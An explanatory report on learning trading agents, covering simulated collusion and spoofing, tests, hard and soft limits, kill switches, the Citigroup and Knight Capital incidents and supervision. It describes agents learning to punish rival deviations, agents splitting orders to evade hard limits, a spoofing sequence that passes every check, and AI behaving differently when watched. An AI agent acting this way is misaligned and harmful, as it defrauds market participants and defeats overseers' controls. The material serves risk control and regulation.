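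Goldstein responds to the point about intent by arguing that regulators have treated communication as the mark of collusion because people rarely manage to collude without it. If algorithms can collude without communicating, the absence of communication no longer shows that a market is competitive. This is a sound reason to monitor outcomes, but it does not settle whether anyone has broken the law.

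### Did the agents simply learn badly?

A more damaging objection is that the restraint comes from incomplete learning. Lillo and Macrì summarise several studies that support this objection for agents that set prices for goods. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested that apparent collusion in a simulated electricity market came from poor exploration. With Nikolay Tchakarov, they later found that simple Q-learning agents got stuck cooperating, while more sophisticated algorithms did not. Lambin also produced high prices with agents that had no memory or gave no weight to future rewards. The threat of punishment could not deter such agents from cutting prices, so something else must have kept their prices high.

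Dou and colleagues also describe over-pruning as poor learning, but they argue that it might persist because all the agents profit from it. At high noise, two agents with a learning rate of 0.1 each scored about 0.8, while two with a rate of 0.001 scored about 0.2. In an extension, agents that could also choose their learning rates settled on high ones.

In their other figures, where one agent used the low rate and the other the high rate, the low-rate agent learned more carefully and scored about 1.2, while the other scored about 0.1. A firm that improved its agent would therefore gain at its rival's expense, and firms, unlike the simulated agents, employ people to look for such improvements. Over-pruning probably survives only where firms cannot tell that their agents learn badly, which may be common. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) compared deep reinforcement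 learning traders with the best possible policy in a realistic simulated market and found that the traders matched the policy's general pattern but could fall short of it in size.

Lambin's explanation fits the price-trigger result less well. It works without memory, whereas these agents lost their extra profit when they could no longer remember the last price. They also reacted to a rival's deviation and traded more cautiously when their discount factor was higher. Incomplete learning helped them find the strategy, since the cautious entry survived only because they had stopped updating it. But once they had found the strategy, small deviations from it were unprofitable.

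Yang questions whether real agents ever get enough training. If one period lasts a second and the market opens for eight and a half hours a day, 20 million periods take about two and a half years and 50 billion take more than 6,000. Market conditions would change long before then. However, firms can train agents much faster in a simulator, and Lillo and Macrì's pairs needed only 50,000 steps each. A firm that trains copies of its agent against one another could teach them restraint before they reach a real market. To coordinate there, the agents would still need rivals that respond in the same way. Yang also finds the study reassuring, because existing competition policy remains largely valid if agents behave roughly as economic theory predicts.

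### Tests a firm can run

The firm needs a simulated market with several learning agents and a known competitive benchmark. Without the benchmark, it cannot tell whether a high profit comes from skill or from agents holding back from competing. The gain from cooperation can be small. In Lillo and Macrì's noisiest market, cooperation saves 22 cents per sale, while random price changes alone move the cost of a sale by about $1.70. The firm would need about 240 sales for the saving to reach twice its standard error.

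If profits are too high, the firm should freeze all the agents and force one of them to deviate for a single period. As in the spoofing test, it can compare paired runs, one with the deviation and one without. It should repeat the test with deviations of several sizes. A punishment starts only when the deviation reaches a certain size, costs the agent that carries it out some profit, and fades after a few periods.

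An agent may also react to past prices for an innocent reason. Real prices contain news, so an agent that buys after a rise may just be following a trend. The firm should therefore run the test in a simulated market where past prices have no bearing on present values, as in Dou and colleagues' market, where each contract's value was independent of the last one's. It can also retrain the agents with random numbers in place of the last price. If they still earn more than the competitive profit, a price trigger is not the cause of the extra profit.

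If no agent punishes the deviation, the firm can train a new agent against the frozen ones. If the new agent earns much more by trading aggressively, the others missed those profits, which points to over-pruning. More exploration or a lower learning rate should then help. The firm should also pair agents from separate training runs. If their restraint disappears, it depended on having trained together, which the firm's agent will not have done with its live rivals.

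The fix for a price trigger is less obvious. Removing past prices from the agent's state worked in Dou and colleagues' simulated market, but in a real market it would discard useful information. Training the agent against a changing group of competitive rivals may be better, because it has fewer chances to learn that restraint is profitable. With either method, choosing between versions of the agent on profit alone would favour collusion, because colluding agents earn more.

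### What rivals' agents hide

All these tests use agents that the firm owns. The firm does not know its rivals' rewards, states or learning rates, or even whether they use learning agents, so it has to build substitutes for them. Copies of its own agent are the easiest to make, but they may overstate how readily agents coordinate. Dou and colleagues gave all their agents the same algorithm in the main experiments, and they think similarity helps agents collude but is not necessary. At low noise, agents with different learning rates still earned well above the competitive profit.

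Testing with copies of one agent may be realistic if several firms buy their agents from one supplier or build them on the same model. Dou and colleagues compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier without dealing with one another. A firm can ask its supplier how many competitors use the same product, but the supplier may refuse to answer.

Forcing an agent to deviate in the live market would be expensive, and the results would be hard to interpret. The firm cannot rerun the same day without the deviation, and the orders it sees are anonymous, so it cannot tell whether a burst of aggressive trading came from a rival's agent punishing the deviation, from news or from an unrelated client. An exchange or regulator that can link orders to firms is better able to look for such patterns. Asking rivals is also risky, because discussing how their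 agents respond to each other could turn tacit coordination into explicit coordination.

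## Judging how far simulated results apply to live markets

A firm that has tested its agent against substitutes for its rivals still has to decide how much weight to give the results. In simulated markets, learning agents have manipulated prices and held back from competing, but it is disputed whether they would do so in a live market.

### The case for trusting simulations

Goldstein argues that simulation is the best available method because the alternatives fail. Theory cannot yet predict how large learning algorithms will affect one another, since economists have not established what an equilibrium between them looks like. Market data do not show which traders use which algorithms. Simulations are easy to repeat, and Goldstein thinks they also avoid the usual weakness of laboratory experiments. People may act differently when they know a researcher is watching, but a trading algorithm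 does not distinguish a laboratory from a real market. Goldstein therefore considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which firms using table-based Q-learning get stuck at prices above the competitive level, and a minimum probability that this happens. But the proof concerns sellers of goods, and no comparable proof exists for neural networks trading in an order book.

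The claim about laboratories has a larger gap. A Q-learning agent cannot suspect that it is in a test, but a real market gives it different inputs, so the same policy can produce different orders. Agents built on language models may not even meet Goldstein's condition. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has compared AI models to teenagers who lie and behave differently when watched, according to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*.

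Goldstein is more cautious in his own paper with Dou and Ji, where they call their experiments qualitative and a "proof-of-concept demonstration". How likely coordination is in practice depends on how live markets differ from the simulated one.

### How long learning takes

Training times vary widely between experiments. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of neural networks on 40,000 sales of ten steps each. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, cite a study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which two table-based agents took about 1.5 million rounds to settle on high prices for goods. The table converts these figures into trading days of eight and a half hours.

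| What the agents learned | Steps | At one step a second | At one step a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| To buy slowly and sell at once (Tsaknaki and colleagues) | 10,500 | 3 hours | 21 days |
| To sell the same share with restraint (Koulouris and Campajola) | 400,000 | 13 days | 3 years |
| To keep goods prices high (Calvano and colleagues) | 1.5 million | 49 days | 12 years |
| To trade with restraint on private information (Dou and colleagues, fastest run) | 20 million | 2.6 years | 157 years |

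Agents trained from scratch in a live market would often run out of time before they learned to coordinate, so coordination is less likely there than in the simulations. The time limit does much less to rule out manipulation by a single agent, which can take far fewer steps to learn.

Better algorithms are also shortening the time it takes to reach collusive prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that soft actor-critic, a deep learning method, reached cooperative prices in some runs. It suggests that if firms can reach these prices faster than with table-based methods, researchers should reconsider how much exploration costs.

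### Exploring with real money

In Dou and colleagues' main experiments, each agent sent about 20 million random orders while it explored. Suppose an agent earns €1.00 per period by competing, and a random order earns €0.10 less on average. Its 20 million random orders would then cost it €2 million. Collusion raised profits by about 10%, which is €0.10 per period in this example, so the agent would need another 20 million periods of collusion to recover the €2 million.

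Firms have good reason to train agents in a simulator first, but in a live market the agents meet rivals they did not train with. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) tested the effect of such a change on agents that had learned together to keep the prices of goods high. Outside their training environment, collusion "consistently breaks down", because each agent had overfitted to its partner. But when the agents could react only to their own past prices, some learned patterns simple enough to persist outside training. A more limited agent may therefore continue colluding in a new market more easily than a sophisticated one.

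Luo and colleagues asked which pre-trained agents sensible firms would choose if the agents had only a limited number of rounds to adapt to each other. They tested Q-learning, language models and a method called UCB, which favors actions it has rarely tried. When both firms had the same costs, each method had at least one pair of choices that led to collusion and that neither firm could gain by switching from. Unequal costs and shorter interactions both greatly reduced collusion between Q-learning agents. Two Q-learning agents from separate training runs could earn less than the competitive profit if neither adapted.

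Training in a simulator therefore weakens coordination, but perhaps only for a while. In earlier studies that Luo and colleagues describe, collusion faded when agents met new partners but returned after about 40,000 rounds. That is little more than one trading day at one round a second, or 78 trading days at one a minute. Relearning would probably take longer in a financial market, where agents cannot see who sent an order. An agent frozen before release could not relearn coordination at all, which is another reason for a firm to freeze its agent.

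### Changing and noisy markets

The rules of Dou and colleagues' simulated market never change. In a discussion of their paper, Yang objected that real conditions vary. If conditions change faster than agents can learn, the agents have no time to develop a price-trigger strategy.

Over-pruning, in which bad luck makes agents abandon aggressive orders, could become more common in a changing market. A firm may raise its agent's learning rate to help it keep up with the changes, and higher learning rates made over-pruning worse in the noisy simulations. A changing market might therefore produce fewer agents that punish their rivals and more that are too cautious. No experiment has tested this directly.

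### Tables and neural networks

Most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, although *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. Results for neural networks that set prices are mixed. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that PPO and deep Q-networks generally end up closer to competitive prices than tabular methods do. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), the same two methods set prices above the competitive level even when the agents had limited information about rivals' prices.

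The choice of market model may explain much of the disagreement. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several algorithms in three models of price competition. The deep learning agents always colluded in one model, but in another they sometimes competed instead. Methods such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy's actions, colluded less than methods that reuse older experience.

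The most informative experiment for trading is Koulouris and Campajola's. It used much the same ten-step selling task as Lillo and Macrì's, but each agent's inputs included all the prices and its own trades so far in that sale. All ten pairs of agents had lower selling costs than they would have had by competing, but higher costs than they would have had by cooperating fully.

Koulouris and Campajola then trained a new agent against a rival that always followed the average learned schedule. The new agent found a cheaper way to sell in all ten runs, so an agent could gain by deviating if its rival did not react. Next, they forced one of the original agents to copy the new agent's first trade. Its partner responded by selling faster from the second step, which pushed the price down while the deviating agent still had shares left. In every pair, whichever agent deviated lost more from this response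 than it had gained. The partner's average result hardly changed.

Koulouris and Campajola found that neural networks can learn to punish a rival during a ten-step sale. This strengthens the case for concern, because brokers perform this kind of task and ten steps had seemed too few for punishment to matter. However, the researchers tested only one deviation, and they set random price changes to almost zero, which makes deviations unusually easy to detect.

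Real agents also have more information than the simplest simulated ones, which could make coordination easier. When Dou and colleagues gave their agents longer histories of prices or past orders, the agents coordinated more strongly and earned higher profits.

The effect of replacing tables with networks thus varies, so a firm should test the algorithm it plans to use. It may also be able to choose a safer one. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) identifies a class of learning agents that cannot collude. It also proves that an agent can do at least as well in the long run as its best single action would have done and still reach very high prices, even though this property might seem to prevent collusion.

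### Number and variety of agents

Most simulations contain two agents with the same design. Differences in learning rate alone do not stop them from coordinating. Dou and colleagues tried all 16 pairings of four learning rates in a market with little noise, and both agents' scores stayed between about 0.3 and 0.8. Differences in costs had a larger effect in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Pairing PPO with a deep Q-network tended to make high prices less likely in the 2025 comparison of pricing algorithms.

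Real firms differ in all these ways at once, so coordination should be weaker than in the simulations. Firms may still be more alike than they appear. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors.

High profits attract new competitors, which should weaken coordination further. This objection is strongest for market making, where any firm with enough capital and technology can offer a better price. It is weaker for Dou and colleagues' informed traders, because a newcomer would need the same private information. Koulouris and Campajola did not test a market with a third agent, but their punishment result also suggests that existing agents may respond aggressively to a newcomer.

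### Surveillance and traders who adapt

Simulated markets rarely include a regulator. In live markets, surveillance and fines should deter some spoofing, but they probably deter less tacit collusion. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communication, and Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* covers similar plans at the US derivatives regulator. Agents that coordinate through prices alone leave no messages to find, so such tools would need to detect reactions to past prices as well as suspicious orders.

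In Byrd's spoofing experiment, the traders who relied on the order book kept doing so however much they lost. Real traders would change their models or leave the market, which should make learned spoofing less profitable in live markets than in the simulation.

### Whether it has happened in a live market

No regulator, court or firm appears to have documented a live deep reinforcement learning agent that learned misconduct on its own, based on news coverage up to early December 2026. Enforcement or court records could still contain a case that the news didn't cover.

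The coverage consists of warnings. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, describes a plausible future harm rather than one that has occurred. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time.

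Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, while chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. In their account, he identified no firm, agent or trade, so the remark is not a documented case.

Some field evidence is consistent with the simulations but does not confirm them. Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion. They also cite a study suggesting that AI-driven trading strategies profit mainly from retail investors who trade on past price patterns, much as their simulated agents profited from investors who ignored news. But agents could also profit from such investors without colluding.

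The lack of a known case is weak evidence that trading agents don't learn misconduct, because outsiders would probably miss most cases. Suppose 20 firms run learning agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of learning some form of misconduct in a year. If outsiders discover and publish only 5% of cases, the chance that none becomes public is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Someone who initially thought this scenario and one without misconduct were equally likely should lower the probability of misconduct only from 50% to about 47%. If outsiders published 80% of cases, the chance that none became public would be 19%, and the probability of misconduct should fall to 16%.

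Detection is probably closer to the low figure, because outsiders cannot trace orders to algorithms and a firm that finds a fault in its own agent has little reason to announce it. But poor detection is not evidence of hidden misconduct, because there may be few agents capable of it. As late as November 2026, human traders did not expect agentic traders soon, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

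### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful data would be order records that show whether a learned policy chose each order and, if so, the network's version, its supplier and whether it was still learning. A regulator could then examine shares in which one market maker adopted a learning agent and a second did so later. If spreads widened only after the second adoption, and did not widen in similar shares without learning agents, coordination between the agents would be a likely explanation.

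Regulators could also run experiments with firms' own agents. Several firms would lend copies, and the regulator would put them in the same simulated market, force one to deviate and record how the others responded. Because the agents had never trained together, the experiment would show whether their restraint persists among unfamiliar agents. The market would still be simulated, but the agents and the differences between them would be real. Firms would want strong guarantees of secrecy, since the agents contain valuable strategies. In related work, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank are jointly studying whether AI agents herd, according to 信報財經新聞.

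A live trial could randomly replace learning agents with conventional algorithms in some shares and compare the spreads. If spreads normally vary by 20% from day to day, detecting a 5% difference would take about 250 share-days in each group, assuming the share-days are independent. Fifty shares, split evenly between the groups, could provide this in ten trading days. But the agents should stay on or off for weeks at a time, because daily switching might disrupt the coordination the trial is meant to measure.

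Firms' records of the versions they rejected before release are another source of evidence. If many firms had found spoofing or punishment in realistic tests, the simulated results would clearly extend beyond simple laboratory agents. There would be much less reason for concern if hundreds of well-trained agents had passed tests capable of detecting such behavior. Regulators could collect these records confidentially and publish the totals, including how many agents each firm tested and how it tested them.

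## Setting trading limits and a way to stop the agent

Tests cannot show for certain how an agent will behave in a live market, so firms also limit what it can do there. These limits act on the agent's orders, so they work even if no one understands the network that produced the orders. A soft limit only triggers a warning, while a hard limit blocks the order, and no trader or agent can override it at the moment of trading.

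EU trading firms must follow RTS 6, the technical standard on algorithmic trading in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). US brokers and dealers must follow the market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Both cover the orders that learning agents send, though neither mentions such agents.

### Price and size checks

The first checks on an order cover its price and size. A price collar blocks a buy order priced too far above the market or a sell order priced too far below it. It catches a misplaced decimal point or a policy that reacts wildly to bad data. It can miss a gradual move, because the market price it uses as a reference moves too. With a 2% collar around the latest price, an agent can raise the price by more than 10% in ten orders that each push it up by 1%. RTS 6 therefore requires collars that apply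 over a period as well as to each order. A second collar of 5% around the price ten minutes earlier would block the fifth order.

Limits on an order's value and number of shares catch errors such as an extra zero. A firm can base these limits on the orders its agent sends in tests. If the largest is 4,000 shares, the firm might set a soft limit at 4,000 and a hard limit at 8,000. The right level also depends on the stock, since an order for 8,000 shares is trivial if ten million trade each day but is 40% of the daily volume if only 20,000 do. Many firms therefore also limit an order to a percentage of the stock's average daily volume.

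A limit on the size of each order can miss a large trade that is split up. A sale of 100,000 shares passes the 8,000-share limit if it is sent as 13 smaller orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that limits on the smaller orders alone are insufficient and that firms should also check their running total against the parent order. It also says that traders should not be able to get round a hard limit by splitting a blocked order. A learning agent might discover this method by itself. If its simulator rejects a 10,000-share order but accepts two of 5,000, ordinary training will favour the two smaller orders.

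The checks therefore need to run outside the network, in ordinary code that the agent cannot change. A penalty in the reward cannot replace them, because the agent will break the limit whenever the expected profit exceeds the penalty. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, puts limits on order size, position and price first. According to earlier FIA slides, the trader, the broker and the exchange can each run pre-trade checks, so an order that gets past one check may still be stopped by another.

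### Citigroup's mistaken basket

An accident at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 shows the difference between hard and soft limits, though it involved a human trader and a conventional algorithm, not a learning agent. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of index units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked the basket's value in only one field. That field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected, because a data feed had failed and the system had multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1.

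A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's other main financial regulator, 65 of these were hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader overrode all at once. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

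An algorithm started selling the shares in slices, on a schedule meant to last all day. Further controls suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. Although only 0.3% of the basket traded, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

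| Check | On 2 May 2022 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | Soft limit of $100 million | Hard limit of $4 billion added |
| Value of the order for each share | Soft limit of $50 million, hard limit of $2 billion | Hard limit cut to $250 million |
| Order compared with average daily volume | Soft limit of 30% | Hard limit of 95% added |
| Price change since the order arrived | Suspension at 15% | Suspension at 5% |

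The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The soft limit on the basket triggered, but its warning omitted the basket's value because of the missing data. Citigroup had raised the price-change threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

The new basket limit is still 69 times the size of the intended trade, so a basket fifty times too large, at $2.9 billion, would pass. Firms set hard limits high to avoid blocking legitimate business, which leaves a wide range of errors that only a soft limit or a more specific hard limit can catch.

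Soft limits protect less when an agent sends the orders, because no trader reads the pop-up warning. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft limit take some effort, such as entering the order again, but nobody can do that for an agent that sends 50 orders a second. The firm has to decide in advance whether a soft limit will hold the order until a person approves it, or let it through and alert staff. An alert doesn't stop the first order, though it may help staff prevent later ones if they respond quickly.

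### Limits on position, messages and losses

The next checks apply to the total across orders. A position limit caps how much the agent may hold, and it should count orders that are still waiting to trade. Suppose the limit is 10,000 shares and the agent holds 8,000. If it posts five buy orders for 1,000 shares each and they all trade, it will hold 13,000. A check that counts waiting orders would block the third. The firm should set the limit based on how much it can afford to lose and how quickly it could sell. A position limit does not stop an agent from buying and selling the same 5,000 shares all day, paying the spread each time.

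A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the agent may send in a given time. A firm can set it slightly above the busiest second in its tests. The limit catches runaway loops, including some that other limits cause. For example, if a check rejects a sale and the market has not moved, the agent's inputs may be unchanged. A frozen policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will then send the same order again. Including rejected orders in training gives the agent a chance to learn a better response. A message limit does not catch damage that builds slowly, such as from sending one badly priced order a minute.

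RTS 6 also requires an execution throttle, which switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person switches it back on. ESMA lets firms leave out a type of check that does not fit their strategy if they justify this in their annual self-assessment. A firm could argue that the throttle does not fit a learning agent because the agent has no fixed strategy to repeat. Counting the agent's trades toward the throttle's limit would be safer than using that exemption.

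A loss limit stops the agent after it has lost a certain amount. If daily results average zero with a standard deviation of €10,000 and follow a normal distribution, a daily limit of €30,000 would stop an agent that is working properly about once in three years. Real markets have more extreme days, so false alarms would be more common. Loss limits also act late. An agent that inflates the price of its own holdings delays the stop further, because it shows a profit just as the problem begins. Valuing large holdings at the price the firm could actually get for them reduces this error.

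### A manipulative sequence that passes every check

Suppose a share trades at about €10, and the agent posts five fake buy orders for 1,000 shares each so that it can sell 1,000 shares at a better price.

| Check | Limit | The agent's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 2% of the market | Fake bids 0.1% below the best bid |
| Order size | 8,000 shares | 1,000 shares each |
| Position, with waiting orders | 10,000 shares | 6,000 shares at most |
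| Messages | 100 a second | 11 in total |
| Daily loss | €30,000 | A gain |

Every order is within the limits, and tightening them would not help much. A position limit below 6,000 shares would block this sequence, but it would also restrict honest trading, and the agent could still spoof with fewer shares. Tacit collusion is even harder to catch with limits, since a maximum cannot stop an agent from trading too little or quoting too wide a spread.

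To catch manipulation, a firm has to examine sequences of orders. RTS 6 requires an automated surveillance system that does this, but allows its alerts to arrive as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual. If the agent spoofed once a minute for eight and a half hours, earning an average of €35 each time after occasional losses, it would make almost €18,000 from 510 spoofs before the first alert. A firm with a learning agent therefore has good reason to run its surveillance system during the day as well.

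### The kill switch and Knight Capital

A kill switch cancels an algorithm's open orders and stops it from sending more. It should block new orders first, because an agent still running may replace its cancelled orders at once. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. Without that information, a firm might have to stop everything to stop one agent. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) clarifies that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, though a firm does not need one button for all its systems. FIA also lists cancel-on-disconnect, in which the exchange cancels a firm's waiting orders if the connection fails. This covers cases where the firm can no longer send the cancellations itself.

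The failure of the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows how much a slow response can cost. Ordinary software caused the failure, not a learning agent. An order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

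Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and bets of about $3.15 billion against another 74. These positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute and ultimately cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of the failure. The loss did not build up evenly, since it depended partly on prices after the orders stopped. But at these average rates, a firm that stopped after five minutes would have had about $740 million in unwanted positions and lost about $50 million.

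Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight's price collar did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would have revealed the fault, whatever its cause.

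Knight's staff had no procedure for such an incident and tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. A firm that responds to a misbehaving agent by reinstalling the previous version takes a similar risk if the data feeds or other software have changed since then. It is safer to stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards.

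The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A firm using a learning agent can write down triggers for stopping it that do not require anyone to diagnose the fault, such as a position above its hard limit or trades that do not match the agent's orders. Software can act on both without waiting for a person.

### What remains after the agent stops

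A kill switch cancels open orders but does not undo completed trades. Suppose an agent buys €2 million of shares and is about to sell futures of equal value to hedge against a fall in the market. If the switch blocks the futures sale, a 3% fall costs the firm €60,000 that the hedge would have covered. The firm must then decide how to sell the shares. Selling them all at once might cost €20,000 in market impact. Spreading the sale over the afternoon might cost only €4,000, but the price could fall further in the meantime.

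Even blocking a single order can leave a trade half finished. According to the PRA, in May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff at first noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it into two orders, and one of them, for two million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction without the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

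Stopping the agent can also hurt other traders. If an agent has posted the best bid at €9.99 and the best offer at €10.01, and the next prices are €9.98 and €10.02, withdrawing its orders doubles the spread from two cents to four. The effect is larger when the agent has orders at several price levels or when other market makers are leaving too. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) calls algorithmic trading firms a major source of liquidity in many of the most actively traded markets.

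RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind, and to test these arrangements every year. A firm can also prepare steps short of a full shutdown, such as letting the agent send only orders that reduce its position, or having a simple hand-written algorithm take over the position and sell it gradually. The second option is better when the firm suspects the agent's policy is faulty, because a faulty policy may also be bad at selling. But if orders are going out as fast as Knight's did, the firm should stop everything immediately and deal with the positions afterwards.

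### Releasing the agent in stages

Small initial limits reduce losses from early mistakes. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits before release on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. Under RTS 6, firms should also monitor an algorithm more closely in the early period, even if it has already worked well on another venue. The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly and that some began with small pilot trades.

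A firm might first give the agent live data but record its orders without sending them. It could then let the agent trade one stock, with orders of up to 100 shares and a maximum position of 1,000 shares, and raise these limits step by step. Each step needs a condition for moving on, such as a month in which the agent trades much as it did in the simulator.

A clean trial rules out only frequent faults. If a serious fault had a 14% chance of appearing on any given day, a trial of 20 trading days would still have a 5% chance of missing it. Small orders can also hide problems that depend on size. An agent that trades 100 shares at a time barely moves the price, so it has little chance to inflate it. An agent limited to a position of 1,000 shares is never tested in the states where it holds 10,000. Each increase in the limits is therefore a new test, and a tenfold increase would undo much of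 the benefit of starting small.

The stages must also expose the system to live trading. Knight had installed its new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the trading programme the code was written for did not begin until 1 August, so the gradual installation did not test the code on a small number of live orders first.

ESMA says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If each weekly update changes the agent's decision in 2% of a fixed set of test situations, no single update looks important, but as many as half of the decisions could differ after half a year. The firm should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully tested, not just with the previous week's.

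### What the EU and US rules require

| | RTS 6 | Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before release and after substantial updates, in a separate environment; yearly stress tests at twice the recent peak volume | No specific tests for algorithms; yearly review of controls, which the chief executive certifies |
| Limits | Price collars, maximum order value and volume, message limits, execution throttles, market and credit risk limits | Blocks on orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates |
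| Monitoring | Real-time monitoring by the trader and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff |
| Stopping | Immediate cancellation of any or all open orders; orderly shutdown | No kill switch named |

The US rule is shorter and leaves more to the firm, but its requirement for "reasonably designed" controls is broad. The SEC applied it to how Knight installed code and responded to the incident, though the rule mentions neither. The rule also requires financial limits to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a client's own checks on its trading agent are not enough.

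RTS 6 requires firms to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", which is difficult to test in a learning agent. When an algorithm follows a written rule, a tester can compare its orders with that rule. A learning agent has no such rule, so the firm first has to express its intentions as something measurable, such as the largest share of the market's volume the agent should account for, or how much of the agent's profit may depend on other traders seeing its waiting orders.

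### What supervisors found lacking

In 2025, the FCA reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At many of the firms, an order that broke a limit could not leave the internal server. This supports the argument that existing safeguards can contain an agent that sends orders of the wrong size or price. However, ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA did not assess learning agents separately.

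The weaknesses were mostly in areas where a learning agent needs more than simple limits. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market scenarios. Some firms mainly tested whether an algorithm functioned properly and relied on surveillance after the trade to catch misconduct, which is too late to keep a manipulative agent out of the market. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations. Others had not clearly assigned responsibility for the limits, or had compliance staff who did not understand them well. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required formal commitments (attestations) from two firms.

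European supervisors reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA reports that most firms had such controls but applied and governed them differently and "not always" robustly. In its 2026 guidance, ESMA tells firms to take account of signals from reinforcement learning and other advanced methods when they set their limits, and to record how often each limit triggers. A limit that never triggers may be too loose, as Citigroup's 15% threshold was, while one that triggers constantly produces more warnings than people can read. The FCA had already found small teams at some firms struggling with large numbers of market-abuse alerts.

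## Supervising the agent while it trades

Automatic limits compare orders with fixed numbers, so a firm still needs people to spot harmful behaviour within those limits. These supervisors usually have a screen, a job title and a kill switch, but to control the agent effectively they must also be able to predict roughly what it will do, notice when it does something else, and stop it in time. An expert can lose any of these abilities while remaining formally in charge.

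### Explaining an order

To foresee an agent's orders, a supervisor needs some idea of what drives them. Software can estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, which nobody can tell just by looking at the neural network. One of the best-known methods uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the calculation goes through the possible groups of members and measures how the winnings change when one member leaves. For a trading agent, the members are its inputs and the winnings are its output, such as the number of shares to buy.

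Suppose an agent buys 200 shares when the order book is buy-heavy and the price has just risen. The software reruns the network with one or both signals set to a neutral value. With neither signal, the agent would buy nothing. It would buy 120 shares with only the buy-heavy book and 40 with only the price rise. If f is the number of shares bought, the Shapley value of the book signal is

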